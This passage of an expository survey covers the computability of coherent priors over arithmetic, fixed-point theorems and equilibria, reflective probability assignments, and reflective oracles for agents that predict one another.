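| Some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA | No | The sentence itself |
| PA is consistent | Yes | PA is inconsistent |
| Toss 1 lands heads | No | The sentence itself |
| Every toss lands tails | Yes | Some toss lands heads |
| Toss 2 lands heads | No | The sentence itself |

The second row adds a false sentence, "PA is inconsistent." PA cannot refute it, because that would prove PA's own consistency. The completed theory is still consistent, but it describes a nonstandard model in which the "proof" of 0 = 1 is coded by a number larger than any ordinary one. If "PA is consistent" had come first on the list, the theory would have included that true sentence instead and been just as coherent.

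The prior assigns probability 1 to every sentence in the completed theory and 0 to the rest. In this example it violates the Gaifman condition, because it assigns probability 1 to the claim that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 and also to the claim, for each ordinary number, that this number does not encode one.

No program can carry out the construction directly, because it would have to determine when no refutation exists. But a program can make provisional verdicts and revise them. At stage s, it searches for refutations for s steps and adds every sentence it has not yet refuted. When it finds a refutation, it reverses that verdict and redoes all the later ones. The first verdict can change only once, the second only once after the first has settled, and so on, so the first six verdicts can change at most 2⁶ − 1 = 63 times. Every verdict eventually settles, so the prior is limit-computable.

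### Mixing completions so that evidence counts

A prior that assigns every sentence probability 0 or 1 can't be updated, because conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes nothing and conditioning on one with probability 0 is undefined. Mercier and colleagues solve this by starting several completions from different observations and taking a weighted average of them.

Suppose completions A, B and C have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A starts with two heads, B with heads then tails, and C with two tails. The probability of heads on toss 2 is then 1/2. If toss 1 lands heads, C is ruled out and A's weight rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so the probability of heads on toss 2 is also 2/3. If toss 1 lands tails, only C remains and the probability falls to 0.

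The average of finitely many limit-computable priors is limit-computable, and so are its conditional probabilities, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictions are. But each completion fixes every future toss, so this agent gives positive probability to only three sequences of tosses. If the tosses depart from all three, its updated beliefs are undefined.

A mixture of infinitely many completions avoids this. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) describes one. A random process generates sentences one after another and discards any that contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. Any consistent sentence might be generated first, so every consistent sentence has positive probability. Demski proves that this prior is coherent with logic, and the same construction works for PA if the process starts from PA's axioms.

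Demski also gives a program that approximates the prior by drawing many random theories and counting how often a given sentence appears before its negation. The program searches longer and longer for contradictions and removes the most recently added sentence when it finds one. Undetected contradictions become rare, and the observed frequency converges to the correct probability.

### Why the level cannot be lower

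No program can approach every probability from below, for the same reason as with normalized M. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), such a program could be used to compute P. The same argument rules out a program that approaches every probability from above.

Mercier and colleagues reach this result by extracting a complete theory from the prior. Either the first sentence on the list or its negation has positive probability, and a program that approaches P from below will eventually find one that does and keep it. The program then looks for either the second sentence or its negation that has positive probability together with the one it kept, and so on down the list. Every finite set of sentences it keeps is consistent, so the program would produce a complete, consistent extension of PA. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

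Limit-computability is therefore the lowest level a coherent prior can reach, but such a prior need not be as hard to compute as the halting problem. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that some completions of PA would not enable a program that consulted them as oracles to solve the halting problem. Mercier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a limit-computable prior fails Putnam's demand for accessibility, because no finite stage of the computation gives any guarantee about the error.

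### Can the agent learn that every raven is black?

Dropping the Gaifman condition also makes it harder to learn general laws. Suppose the ravens are numbered, and let S be the sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, and the only raven that is not black has the smallest such number". S is consistent with PA, so Demski's prior, started from PA's axioms, gives it some positive probability, say 1/1000. For each ordinary number n, S implies that raven n is black, so seeing black ravens never lowers the probability of S. However many black ravens the agent sees, its probability for "every raven is black" never exceeds 0.999.

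Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, set out to construct a prior that does learn such laws. They work in higher-order logic, which can also make general claims about properties and functions. If every raven is black, so are the first n, and conditional probability gives

P(all are black | first n are black) = P(all are black) / P(first n are black)

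This ratio approaches 1 exactly when the denominator approaches the numerator and the numerator is positive. The Gaifman condition guarantees that the denominator approaches the numerator. To make the numerator positive, Hutter and colleagues use the *Cournot condition*, which requires positive probability for every sentence that has a *separating model*. In such a model, any two named functions that differ must differ at some named argument. If some raven is not black, for example, the language must have a name for such a raven. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every general law that has a separating model if and only if the prior satisfies both conditions.

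A prior that treats each raven as a separate fair coin flip satisfies the Gaifman condition but not the Cournot condition. After any number of black ravens, it still assigns probability 1/2 to the next one being black, and it assigns probability 1 to some raven not being black.

To prove that a suitable prior exists, we list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because it is true in the model chosen for it, and the prior satisfies the Gaifman condition because all the chosen models are separating.

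This is an existence proof, since it gives no way to compile the list or find the models. Hutter and colleagues also describe a procedure that assigns probabilities to sentences one at a time by splitting the probability at each branch of a tree. They point out that it is not an algorithm, because it requires knowing which combinations of sentences have models, and no program can decide that. They leave open how to approximate the prior, and don't prove that any approximation converges.

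Mercier and colleagues prove that no program's estimates can converge to a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition, given two assumptions. The first is that every name for a number in the language is provably equal to an ordinary numeral. The second is that the prior gives positive probability to the Peano axioms, which higher-order logic can state in a single sentence. Updating on that sentence preserves the Gaifman condition, so the updated probabilities must be 1 for true arithmetical sentences and 0 for false ones. No program's estimates can converge to those probabilities, so none can converge to the prior either.

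One might keep only part of the Gaifman condition and require the agent to become certain of every true Pi-1 sentence, such as "this program never halts", as it sees more cases. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that this requirement, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some true Pi-2 sentences. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their result.

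A sentence of the form "this program halts on every input" is Pi-2. If it is false, the program runs forever on some input. The agent becomes certain of that Pi-1 fact, so its probability for the Pi-2 sentence falls to 0. If the probabilities of all true Pi-2 sentences stayed above some fixed level, such as 1/100, we could use the agent's estimates to identify, in the limit, which programs halt on every input. No limit-computable procedure, meaning one that may revise each answer finitely many times, can do that, so some true Pi-2 sentences must fall to or below any such level.

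Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening logical omniscience instead. One option is to spread probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. Another is to require only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. A third, logical induction, requires coherence only in the limit of infinite time.

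## When does a fixed-point proof yield an algorithm?

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences may come across a sentence about its own probabilities, such as "this agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.3". If the agent gives it 0.2, the sentence is true and 0.2 is too low, but if it gives 0.4, the sentence is false and 0.4 is too high. Players in a game have a similar circular problem, because each player's best strategy depends on what the others do. In both cases a solution is a *fixed point*, an input that a function maps to itself.

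Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a bank failure frightens depositors and makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The graph crosses the diagonal at p = 0.5, the only forecast that stays accurate after it is announced.

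The sentence about 0.3 gives a graph that jumps, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply, but Kakutani's does. Kakutani's theorem lets the function return a set of points, provided that each set is non-empty and convex and that the graph contains all its limit points. It guarantees that some point belongs to the set the function returns for it. Here, the function returns 1 for probabilities below 0.3 and 0 for probabilities above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, we let it return every value from 0 to 1. The graph runs along the top of the square, drops vertically at 0.3 and continues along the bottom. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, so 0.3 is a fixed point.

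### Points that barely move

A program that searches for a fixed point might stop at a point that the function moves by less than some small ε. Such a point can be far from any true fixed point. For example, the function x + (1 − x)/1,000,000 moves 0 by only a millionth, but its only fixed point is 1.

For a computable function, a program can always find a point that barely moves. The method rests on Sperner's lemma, a fact about labeled triangles that the economist Herbert Scarf turned into a practical search in 1967. Take a triangle whose points have three non-negative coordinates that add up to 1, and let the function f send (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₂, x₃, x₁). Joining the midpoints of the sides cuts the triangle into four smaller ones. Label each corner of these with the number of a coordinate that f reduces:

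| Point | Where f sends it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| (½, ½, 0) | (½, 0, ½) | 2 |
| (0, ½, ½) | (½, ½, 0) | 3 |
| (½, 0, ½) | (0, ½, ½) | 1 |

The search treats every edge with labels 1 and 2 as a door. The outer side from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) has the labels 1, 2, 2, so it has one door. That door leads into a small triangle labeled 1, 2, 1, which has one other door, between the midpoints (½, ½, 0) and (½, 0, ½). This second door leads to the central triangle, which has all three labels and contains the fixed point (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

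The walk works on any finer grid too. A small triangle with a door but no label 3 has exactly two doors, so the walk can continue, and it never enters the same triangle twice. Only one outer side can have doors, and it has an odd number of them, so at least one walk that starts there never comes back out. That walk can stop only in a triangle with all three labels. In such a triangle, each coordinate fails to rise at one of the corners. If the triangle is small enough, continuity prevents any coordinate from rising much anywhere in it, and since the three changes add up to zero, none can fall much either.

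A program that can only approximate f may be unable to tell whether a coordinate falls or stays the same. It can instead use a coordinate that rises by less than a tiny margin, because it can always confirm that condition. *Brouwer's fixed point theorem with sequentially at most one fixed point* (2011) therefore treats the approximate version of the theorem, but not the exact one, as constructively proved.

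Finer grids yield points that the function moves less and less. By compactness, some subsequence of these points converges to a fixed point, but the full sequence may keep switching between different parts of the region. If the function has only one fixed point, a program can find it by cutting the region into small pieces and discarding each piece once it confirms that the function moves every point in it. What remains shrinks toward the fixed point.

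### A computable function with no computable fixed point

In one dimension, every computable function from [0, 1] to itself has a computable fixed point. If the function fixes some fraction, that fraction is a computable fixed point. Otherwise, a program can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval, checking each time whether the function moves the midpoint left or right. Each check halts because the midpoint is a fraction, so the function must move it.

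That argument doesn't determine which case holds, and no single program handles both. Let f leave every number between 1/4 and 3/4 unchanged, send smaller numbers to 1/4 and send larger ones to 3/4. Raising the graph by a trillionth leaves only one fixed point, just above 3/4, and lowering it by a trillionth leaves only one, just below 1/4. A program that approximates a fixed point of f to within 0.1 reads the function's values to finitely many digits before it answers. Those digits are also compatible with f shifted slightly up or down, so the program can give the same answer for both shifted functions, and that answer can't be within 0.1 of both fixed points.

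In two dimensions, there may not even be a separate program for each function. The Soviet mathematician V. P. Orevkov gave the first example in 1963, and Günter Baigger gave a stronger one in 1985. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) explains both. Both examples start with a list of intervals that covers every computable number between 0 and 1 but not every real number.

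To produce such a list, consider infinite strings of bits in which the mth bit differs from whatever program m prints when given the number m. If program m prints nothing, either bit will do. Such strings exist, but none is computable. If program m printed the kth bit of one of them on every input k, it would print the mth bit on input m, which the definition rules out. A finite string is dead once some program m has halted on input m and printed the string's mth bit. Each dead string gives an interval containing the numbers whose binary digits start with that string. For example, 101 gives the interval from 5/8 to 6/8. The digits of any computable number eventually form a dead string, so some interval covers the number, but no interval covers the numbers given by the infinite strings described above.

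Pairs of intervals give rectangles that cover every computable point of the square. Orevkov, in effect, squashes these rectangles one by one onto the boundary of the square without moving the boundary, then rotates the square by 90°. Every output lies on the boundary, so a fixed point would have to lie there too, but the rotation moves every boundary point. This doesn't contradict Brouwer's theorem, because the function is defined only at computable points and has no continuous extension to the whole square.

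Baigger's function is defined on the whole square. Each stage of the construction adds a batch of rectangles, and the target is the lowest point on the diagonal that no rectangle has covered so far. The function moves points near the edge of the covered region toward the target, by amounts that shrink to zero at the edge. When the next batch shifts the target, the construction gradually rotates the direction of movement until it points at the new target. The construction fails in one dimension because movement can't reverse direction there without stopping. Later stages don't change values deep inside the covered region, and the function is computable.

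Every computable point eventually lies inside the covered region, where the function moves it. The fixed points lie on horizontal and vertical lines that the rectangles miss. One fixed point is (v, v), the limit of the targets. Each new target is at least as high as the last, so v is lower semicomputable, but v is not computable because the function moves every computable point.

*Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) draws the same contrast between one dimension and two. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) notes the irony that Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, is best known for a theorem that has no constructive proof.

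Every computable function from the square to itself still has a limit-computable fixed point. A program can divide the square into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, and drop a small square once it confirms that the function moves every point in it. The remaining squares form a tree whose infinite branches lead to fixed points. The program can always guess the first branch that it has not yet ruled out. At each level, the guess eventually stops changing, like the verdicts in the completed theory of arithmetic, so the guesses converge to a fixed point. Not every compactness argument yields a limit-computable solution. *Computability and Analysis* also reports that some computable bounded sequences have no limit-computable *cluster point*, meaning a point to which a subsequence converges.

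Economists use fixed-point theorems to prove that markets have prices at which supply equals demand. Velupillai (2004), in *A Primer on the Tools and Concepts of Computable Economics*, cites the mathematician Stephen Smale's view that the main existence problems can now be solved without these theorems, by attacking the equations directly with more algorithmic mathematics. A better proof may well give a better approximation method, but it can't always give exact prices. In 1999 Marcel Richter and Kam-Chau Wong used functions like Baigger's to construct economies that have computable ingredients but no computable equilibrium.

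### Nash equilibria, one game at a time

A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly randomized, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has one. Any random mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so a player's best replies form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

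An algorithm can find an equilibrium when the payoffs are exact integers. Difficulties arise when the payoffs are real numbers that a program can only approximate. With a single player, this is the earlier problem of choosing between two buttons of nearly equal value. Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, uses a two-player game based on matching pennies to show a further difficulty. Each player shows heads or tails. The column player pays the row player a if both show heads, b if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If a and b are positive, then in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability b/(a + b).

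If a is one millionth and b is three millionths, that probability is 3/4. If we swap the payoffs, it is 1/4, and if both payoffs are zero, any strategies form an equilibrium. Suppose a program receives better and better approximations of two payoffs that are both zero. It must print a probability to within 0.1 after reading only finitely many digits, when the payoffs could still be tiny positive numbers in the ratio 1 to 3 or 3 to 1. Whatever it prints is wrong for at least one of these games. Yet each game has a computable equilibrium whenever its payoffs are computable, because either both payoffs are zero and probability 1/2 works, or a program can divide b by a + b.

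The program cannot perform a task that Pauly calls *robust division*, which means dividing if the denominator is positive and returning any number if both numbers are zero. An oracle that picks the largest number from a finite list is not enough to perform robust division. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is exactly as hard as performing finitely many robust divisions, even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

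Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, extend the analysis to any finite number of players. They show that a program can find an equilibrium if it may erase its output and start again finitely many times. Roughly, the program guesses which actions each player uses and which of certain quantities are zero, and it starts again when a guess proves wrong. The size of the game gives an upper bound on the number of restarts. Every finite game with computable payoffs has a computable equilibrium, since an ordinary program could have the right guesses built in. But there is no general way to tell whether the current guess is the last.

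Nash's use of a fixed-point theorem makes equilibria look less computable than they are. Baigger's function has no computable fixed point, but equilibria are solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities, which can encode far less noncomputable information.

The difficulty also disappears when the answer is unique. Crook and Pauly show that a single program finds the equilibrium of any game that has exactly one. If a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, a program can compute that payoff even when it can't compute the strategies. In a zero-sum game, for example, the amount each side can secure is computable from the payoffs, but a strategy that secures it may not be.

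Randomization helps only partly. A program that flips coins can have a positive chance of outputting an equilibrium for any given game. Crook and Pauly show that such a program can be designed to detect its bad guesses or to have a known minimum chance of success, but not both.

How much this matters depends on why one wants an equilibrium. Crook and Pauly argue that if equilibrium is to result from rational play, each player must be able to work out their own part, so together the players could compute the whole equilibrium. Someone content with an *ε-equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, can reply that a program can find one by checking a fine enough grid of strategies. But this changes the claim, because an ε-equilibrium may be far from an exact one. In matching pennies with payoffs of a few millionths, for example, almost any behavior qualifies unless ε is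 also tiny.

### The price of approximation

Even the approximate search can take impractically long. In one dimension, each halving of the interval gives one more binary digit. In the triangle, each extra binary digit of grid precision quadruples the number of small triangles, and the walk through the doors may visit a large share of them. In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that in three or more dimensions, any method that relies only on evaluating the function needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of digits.

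A method that can inspect the function's formula might do better. To study this possibility, Papadimitriou defined the class *PPAD*. In its model problem, the input is one end of a path in an enormous graph and a fast way to find each node's neighbors, and the task is to find another end, of that path or any other. Sperner's walk has this form. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game with integer payoffs is *PPAD-complete*, meaning that it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. With three or more players, a game with integer payoffs may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, and finding an exact equilibrium is complete for another class, FIXP.

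These results do not prove that equilibria are hard to find. Crook and Pauly say only that efficient algorithms for such problems are widely believed not to exist. A proof that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms would also prove P ≠ NP, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check. Cryptographers have shown that PPAD is hard if certain cryptographic problems are.

Loose approximations take less time to compute. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that every two-player game with n actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly at random from a list of about (log n)/ε² actions, possibly with repeats. Trying all such lists takes more than polynomial time but far less than exponential time.

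### Probabilities that describe themselves

Brouwer's theorem and Nash's theorem both come with a search that gets close to a solution in some useful sense, but a 2013 result from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, came with none. In work done around a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability assignment. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no such language can define its own truth.

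Start with a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and add a new symbol P to its language. An assignment of probabilities to the sentences of the larger language should be coherent, give probability 1 to T, and know its own values. An obvious way to state the last requirement, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, is

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

P is the symbol inside the quotation marks and the assignment itself outside them. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this requirement is too strong. Let the liar sentence G state that P(G) < 1. If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, and the requirement then makes P(G) less than 1.

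Christiano and his colleagues keep only one direction, now called the *reflection principle*:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The liar sentence now has probability exactly 1. The agent is certain that this probability exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but it is also wrongly certain that the probability is below 1, an error smaller than any ordinary fraction. The sentence "This sentence has probability below 0.3" can only have probability 0.3. The agent is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and it assigns probability 0.3 to the value being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more.

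This agent must violate the Gaifman condition because it is certain that the liar sentence's probability falls short of 1 by at least 1/n for some whole number n, but is also certain, for each particular n, that the shortfall is smaller than 1/n.

To prove that such an assignment exists, we represent each assignment as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The language has infinitely many sentences, so the space has infinitely many dimensions. The proof then consists of checking the conditions of the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952.

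- Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give T probability 1. It is non-empty because T has a model, it is convex because the average of two coherent assignments is coherent, and it is compact.
- For any assignment Q in A, collect all the true statements of the form "Q(φ) lies between a and b", and write them with the symbol P in place of Q. Let F(Q) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of all of these.
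- F(Q) is non-empty, because one can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as Q. It is also convex, since the average of two assignments that are certain of a statement is certain of it too.
- The graph of F contains its limit points. Suppose assignments Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and members of F(Q₁), F(Q₂), … converge to R. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, so is Qₙ(φ) for all large n. The corresponding members are then certain of this, and so is R.

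Kakutani's theorem gives an assignment that belongs to its own set and so satisfies the reflection principle. The last step fails if the principle uses "at most" instead of "less than", because values strictly outside an interval can converge to its endpoint. The same theorem proves that reflective oracles exist.

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) shows from another direction why the small error matters. It starts with basic axioms for probability and a rule that gives probability 1 to everything the system proves. Adding the axiom "if P(φ) = 1, then P('P(φ) = 1') = 1" makes the system inconsistent. Let L state that P(L) is not 1. If P(L) were 1, the new axiom would make the agent certain of that, hence certain that L is false, and P(L) would be 0. So P(L) is not 1. This proves L, so the rule gives L probability 1, which is a contradiction.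 The reflection principle avoids this contradiction because an agent with P(L) = 1 need only be certain that P(L) exceeds each fraction below 1.

The agent also can't fully recognize its own reflectiveness. The *Walkthrough* reports a contradiction if the agent is certain of the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the agent can't even give positive probability to its own coherence combined with a general principle of this kind.

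No program can compute a reflective assignment when T includes Peano arithmetic, because no program can compute any coherent assignment that gives those axioms probability 1, even one that doesn't describe itself. Kakutani's theorem doesn't cause this uncomputability, but the proof that uses it doesn't show how far from computable the assignment is.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, by Sam Eisenstat and a collaborator, later presented a limit-computable assignment that satisfies the reflection principle. The original proof used a new symbol P, about which T has no axioms. The later construction replaces P with an arithmetical formula that defines the assignment. T may prove facts about this formula, and those facts could contradict what the agent has to believe about itself, so the construction keeps T from proving much about it. The post calls this method "technical and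 not fundamental". Still, it shows that a reflective assignment can exist at the lowest level of the arithmetical hierarchy possible for any coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic.

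## Can agents compute predictions of one another?

In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the two pennies match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, player 1 will run player 2, which will run player 1, and so on, and neither will ever show a penny. A better method of prediction would not help. If player 1 were going to show heads and player 2 could work this out, player 2 would show tails. If player 1 could work that out in turn, it would show tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to show heads.

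Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a halting oracle does not solve the problem either, because a program with such an oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, an opponent that uses the same oracle. Game theory avoids the problem by listing the players separately from the rest of the world and looking for a Nash equilibrium, but this does not explain how players who start with beliefs about each other and update them would come to play such an equilibrium.

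### A class that contains its own best replies

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which such players do approach an equilibrium. Their players repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves, and maximize expected discounted payoff under a prior over the others' strategies. If each prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-equilibrium.

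The condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their priors. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains a best reply for any player whose prior covers the class.

Small classes with this property exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The *grim trigger* strategy gₜ cooperates through round t, or until someone defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every t, along with a version that never defects first. Suppose a player's prior covers this class. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Until then, both players have always cooperated, so the only decision is when to defect first.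 The best reply is therefore also a grim trigger strategy.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that this fails once the class also includes *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who defects in round 5, expecting the opponent to defect in round 6, may now want to cooperate again in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will return to cooperating. No grim trigger strategy cooperates after a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so this strategy is outside the class.

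We could add the missing reply, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why we may have to keep adding replies forever. The other player's prior must then cover the new strategy, which changes that player's best reply, and the new best reply may be missing too. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive probability. The computable strategies are countable, but a best reply to a mixture of them all need not be computable, much as AIXI is not.

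### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues replaced the halting oracle with one that can randomize. Let T be a program that can flip coins and consult an oracle O, and that prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. A query (T, x, p) asks whether T, given input x and the same oracle, prints 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and any randomness in its answer is fresh each time. Let λ(1 | x) and λ(0 | x) be the probabilities that T prints 1 and 0. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every T, x and fraction p:

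- when λ(1 | x) > p, it answers 1 with certainty;
- when λ(0 | x) > 1 − p, it answers 0 with certainty.

If T always halts, the second condition applies exactly when λ(1 | x) is less than p. The oracle may then randomize only when λ(1 | x) equals p.

The oracle has to randomize because a program can query it about whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, and then print the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability a, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 with certainty, so a would be 1 and 1 − a would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − a were below 1/2, a would have to be 0 and 1 − a would be 1, also a contradiction. So a is exactly 1/2 for every reflective oracle. If the query uses 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives a = 0.7, and the program prints 1 with probability 0.3.

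The oracle can still be consistent if the program queries it many times, for example by asking 99 times and printing whichever answer it received less often. As a, the probability that the oracle answers 1, rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the program prints 1 falls continuously from 1 to 0. It therefore equals 1/2 for some value of a, and the oracle is consistent at that value. An oracle that always gave the same answer to the same query would be limited to a = 0 or a = 1, and neither is consistent.

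The oracle's answers are less constrained when a program may run forever. If T prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. For p between 0.3 and 0.5, Leike and colleagues allow any answer, while Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff q in that range, with the answer 1 below q and 0 above it. A program can locate q to within 1/1024 with ten queries by repeated halving. Treating q as the probability of a 1, and 1 − q as the probability of a 0, turns any program into a predictor whose probabilities add up to 1, because the oracle in effect reassigns the probability that a semimeasure loses.

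### One query per decision

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with a single query to its oracle. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that simulates the world once under each action, obtains utilities u₀ and u₁, and prints 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. Averaged over the world's randomness, this probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

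If the actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal. The agent therefore never has to detect a tie, a task at which ordinary programs fail.

The simulated world may contain other agents of the same kind. Simulating them causes no regress, because each agent queries the oracle once and then acts. In matching pennies, suppose action 1 is heads and player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6. Player 1's program E would print 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.6, so player 1's query would return heads with certainty. Player 2's query would then have to return tails with certainty, which contradicts the 0.6. The oracle's answers are consistent only if each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

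Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. They also show that every equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

### From an existence proof to a search

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues assign each query a probability that the oracle answers 1, and each state of each program a probability that the program goes on to print 1. These probabilities constrain each other. If a program flips a fair coin in some state, for example, the probability for that state must be the average of the probabilities for the two states that may follow. If the program queries the oracle instead, the average is weighted by the probabilities of the oracle's two answers. A set of probabilities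 that meets all the constraints is a fixed point, and the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists.

The proof gives no way to find the fixed point. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the resulting probabilities seemed as if they might be outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

The 2015 paper did include a constructive result for finite sets of queries. Suppose there are n queries, and each query's program calls the oracle at most B times, only on queries in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn these queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any equilibrium of the game gives suitable answer probabilities, so any algorithm for finding equilibria also finds the oracle's answers. Each query has a main player, whose chance of choosing action 1 is the oracle's chance of answering 1. If that chance is a, a program that prints 1 only when two separate calls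 on the query both return 1 does so with probability a². Expected payoffs are linear in each player's own probability, so the main player alone can't represent both calls. The game therefore gives each main player B copies, and a variant of matching pennies against extra players forces each copy to use the main player's probability. The program that contradicts the oracle makes one call on one query, so its game has three players.

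A year later, Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approach a reflective oracle for all queries at once. Their method searches through finite pieces of an oracle:

1. List all the queries. At stage k, a *partial oracle* gives each of the first k queries a probability of answering 1, chosen from the multiples of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1.
2. Test the partial oracle by running the program in each of these queries for k steps, on every possible sequence of coin flips. If a program asks a query that is not yet covered, stop it without output. Slightly reduce the probability of each answer to allow for rounding. The results are lower bounds on the probabilities that each program prints 0 and 1.
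3. Reject the partial oracle if these lower bounds already show that one of its answers breaks a condition of reflectivity.
4. If it passes, extend it to stage k + 1 by adding the next query and adjusting the earlier probabilities by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes the test, go back and try another partial oracle.

Suppose the first query on the list is about the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, and that this program takes 20 steps to finish. Before stage 20 the test has no output to check, so the search may assign the query an answer probability of 0. At stage 20 the program finishes and almost always prints 1, so the value 0 fails the test. The permitted adjustment is far too small to correct this value, and the search has to backtrack until it finds values close to 1/2.

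Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ of them, so the search can return to any given stage only finitely often, and the choice at each stage eventually stops changing. Along the final sequence, the lower bounds rise to the true probabilities, so any violation of reflectivity would eventually have shown up in a test. The limit is therefore a reflective oracle, and it is limit-computable. The search is impractical, since stage 10 already has about 10³⁰ partial oracles.

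Leike and colleagues describe their proof as constructive, but it depends on the earlier one. The search could fail if every partial oracle eventually had no acceptable extension. To rule this out, they take a reflective oracle, which exists by the fixed-point theorem, and round its probabilities at every stage. The rounded versions all pass the test and extend one another, so at least one sequence of partial oracles can always be extended.

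### Weaker than a halting oracle

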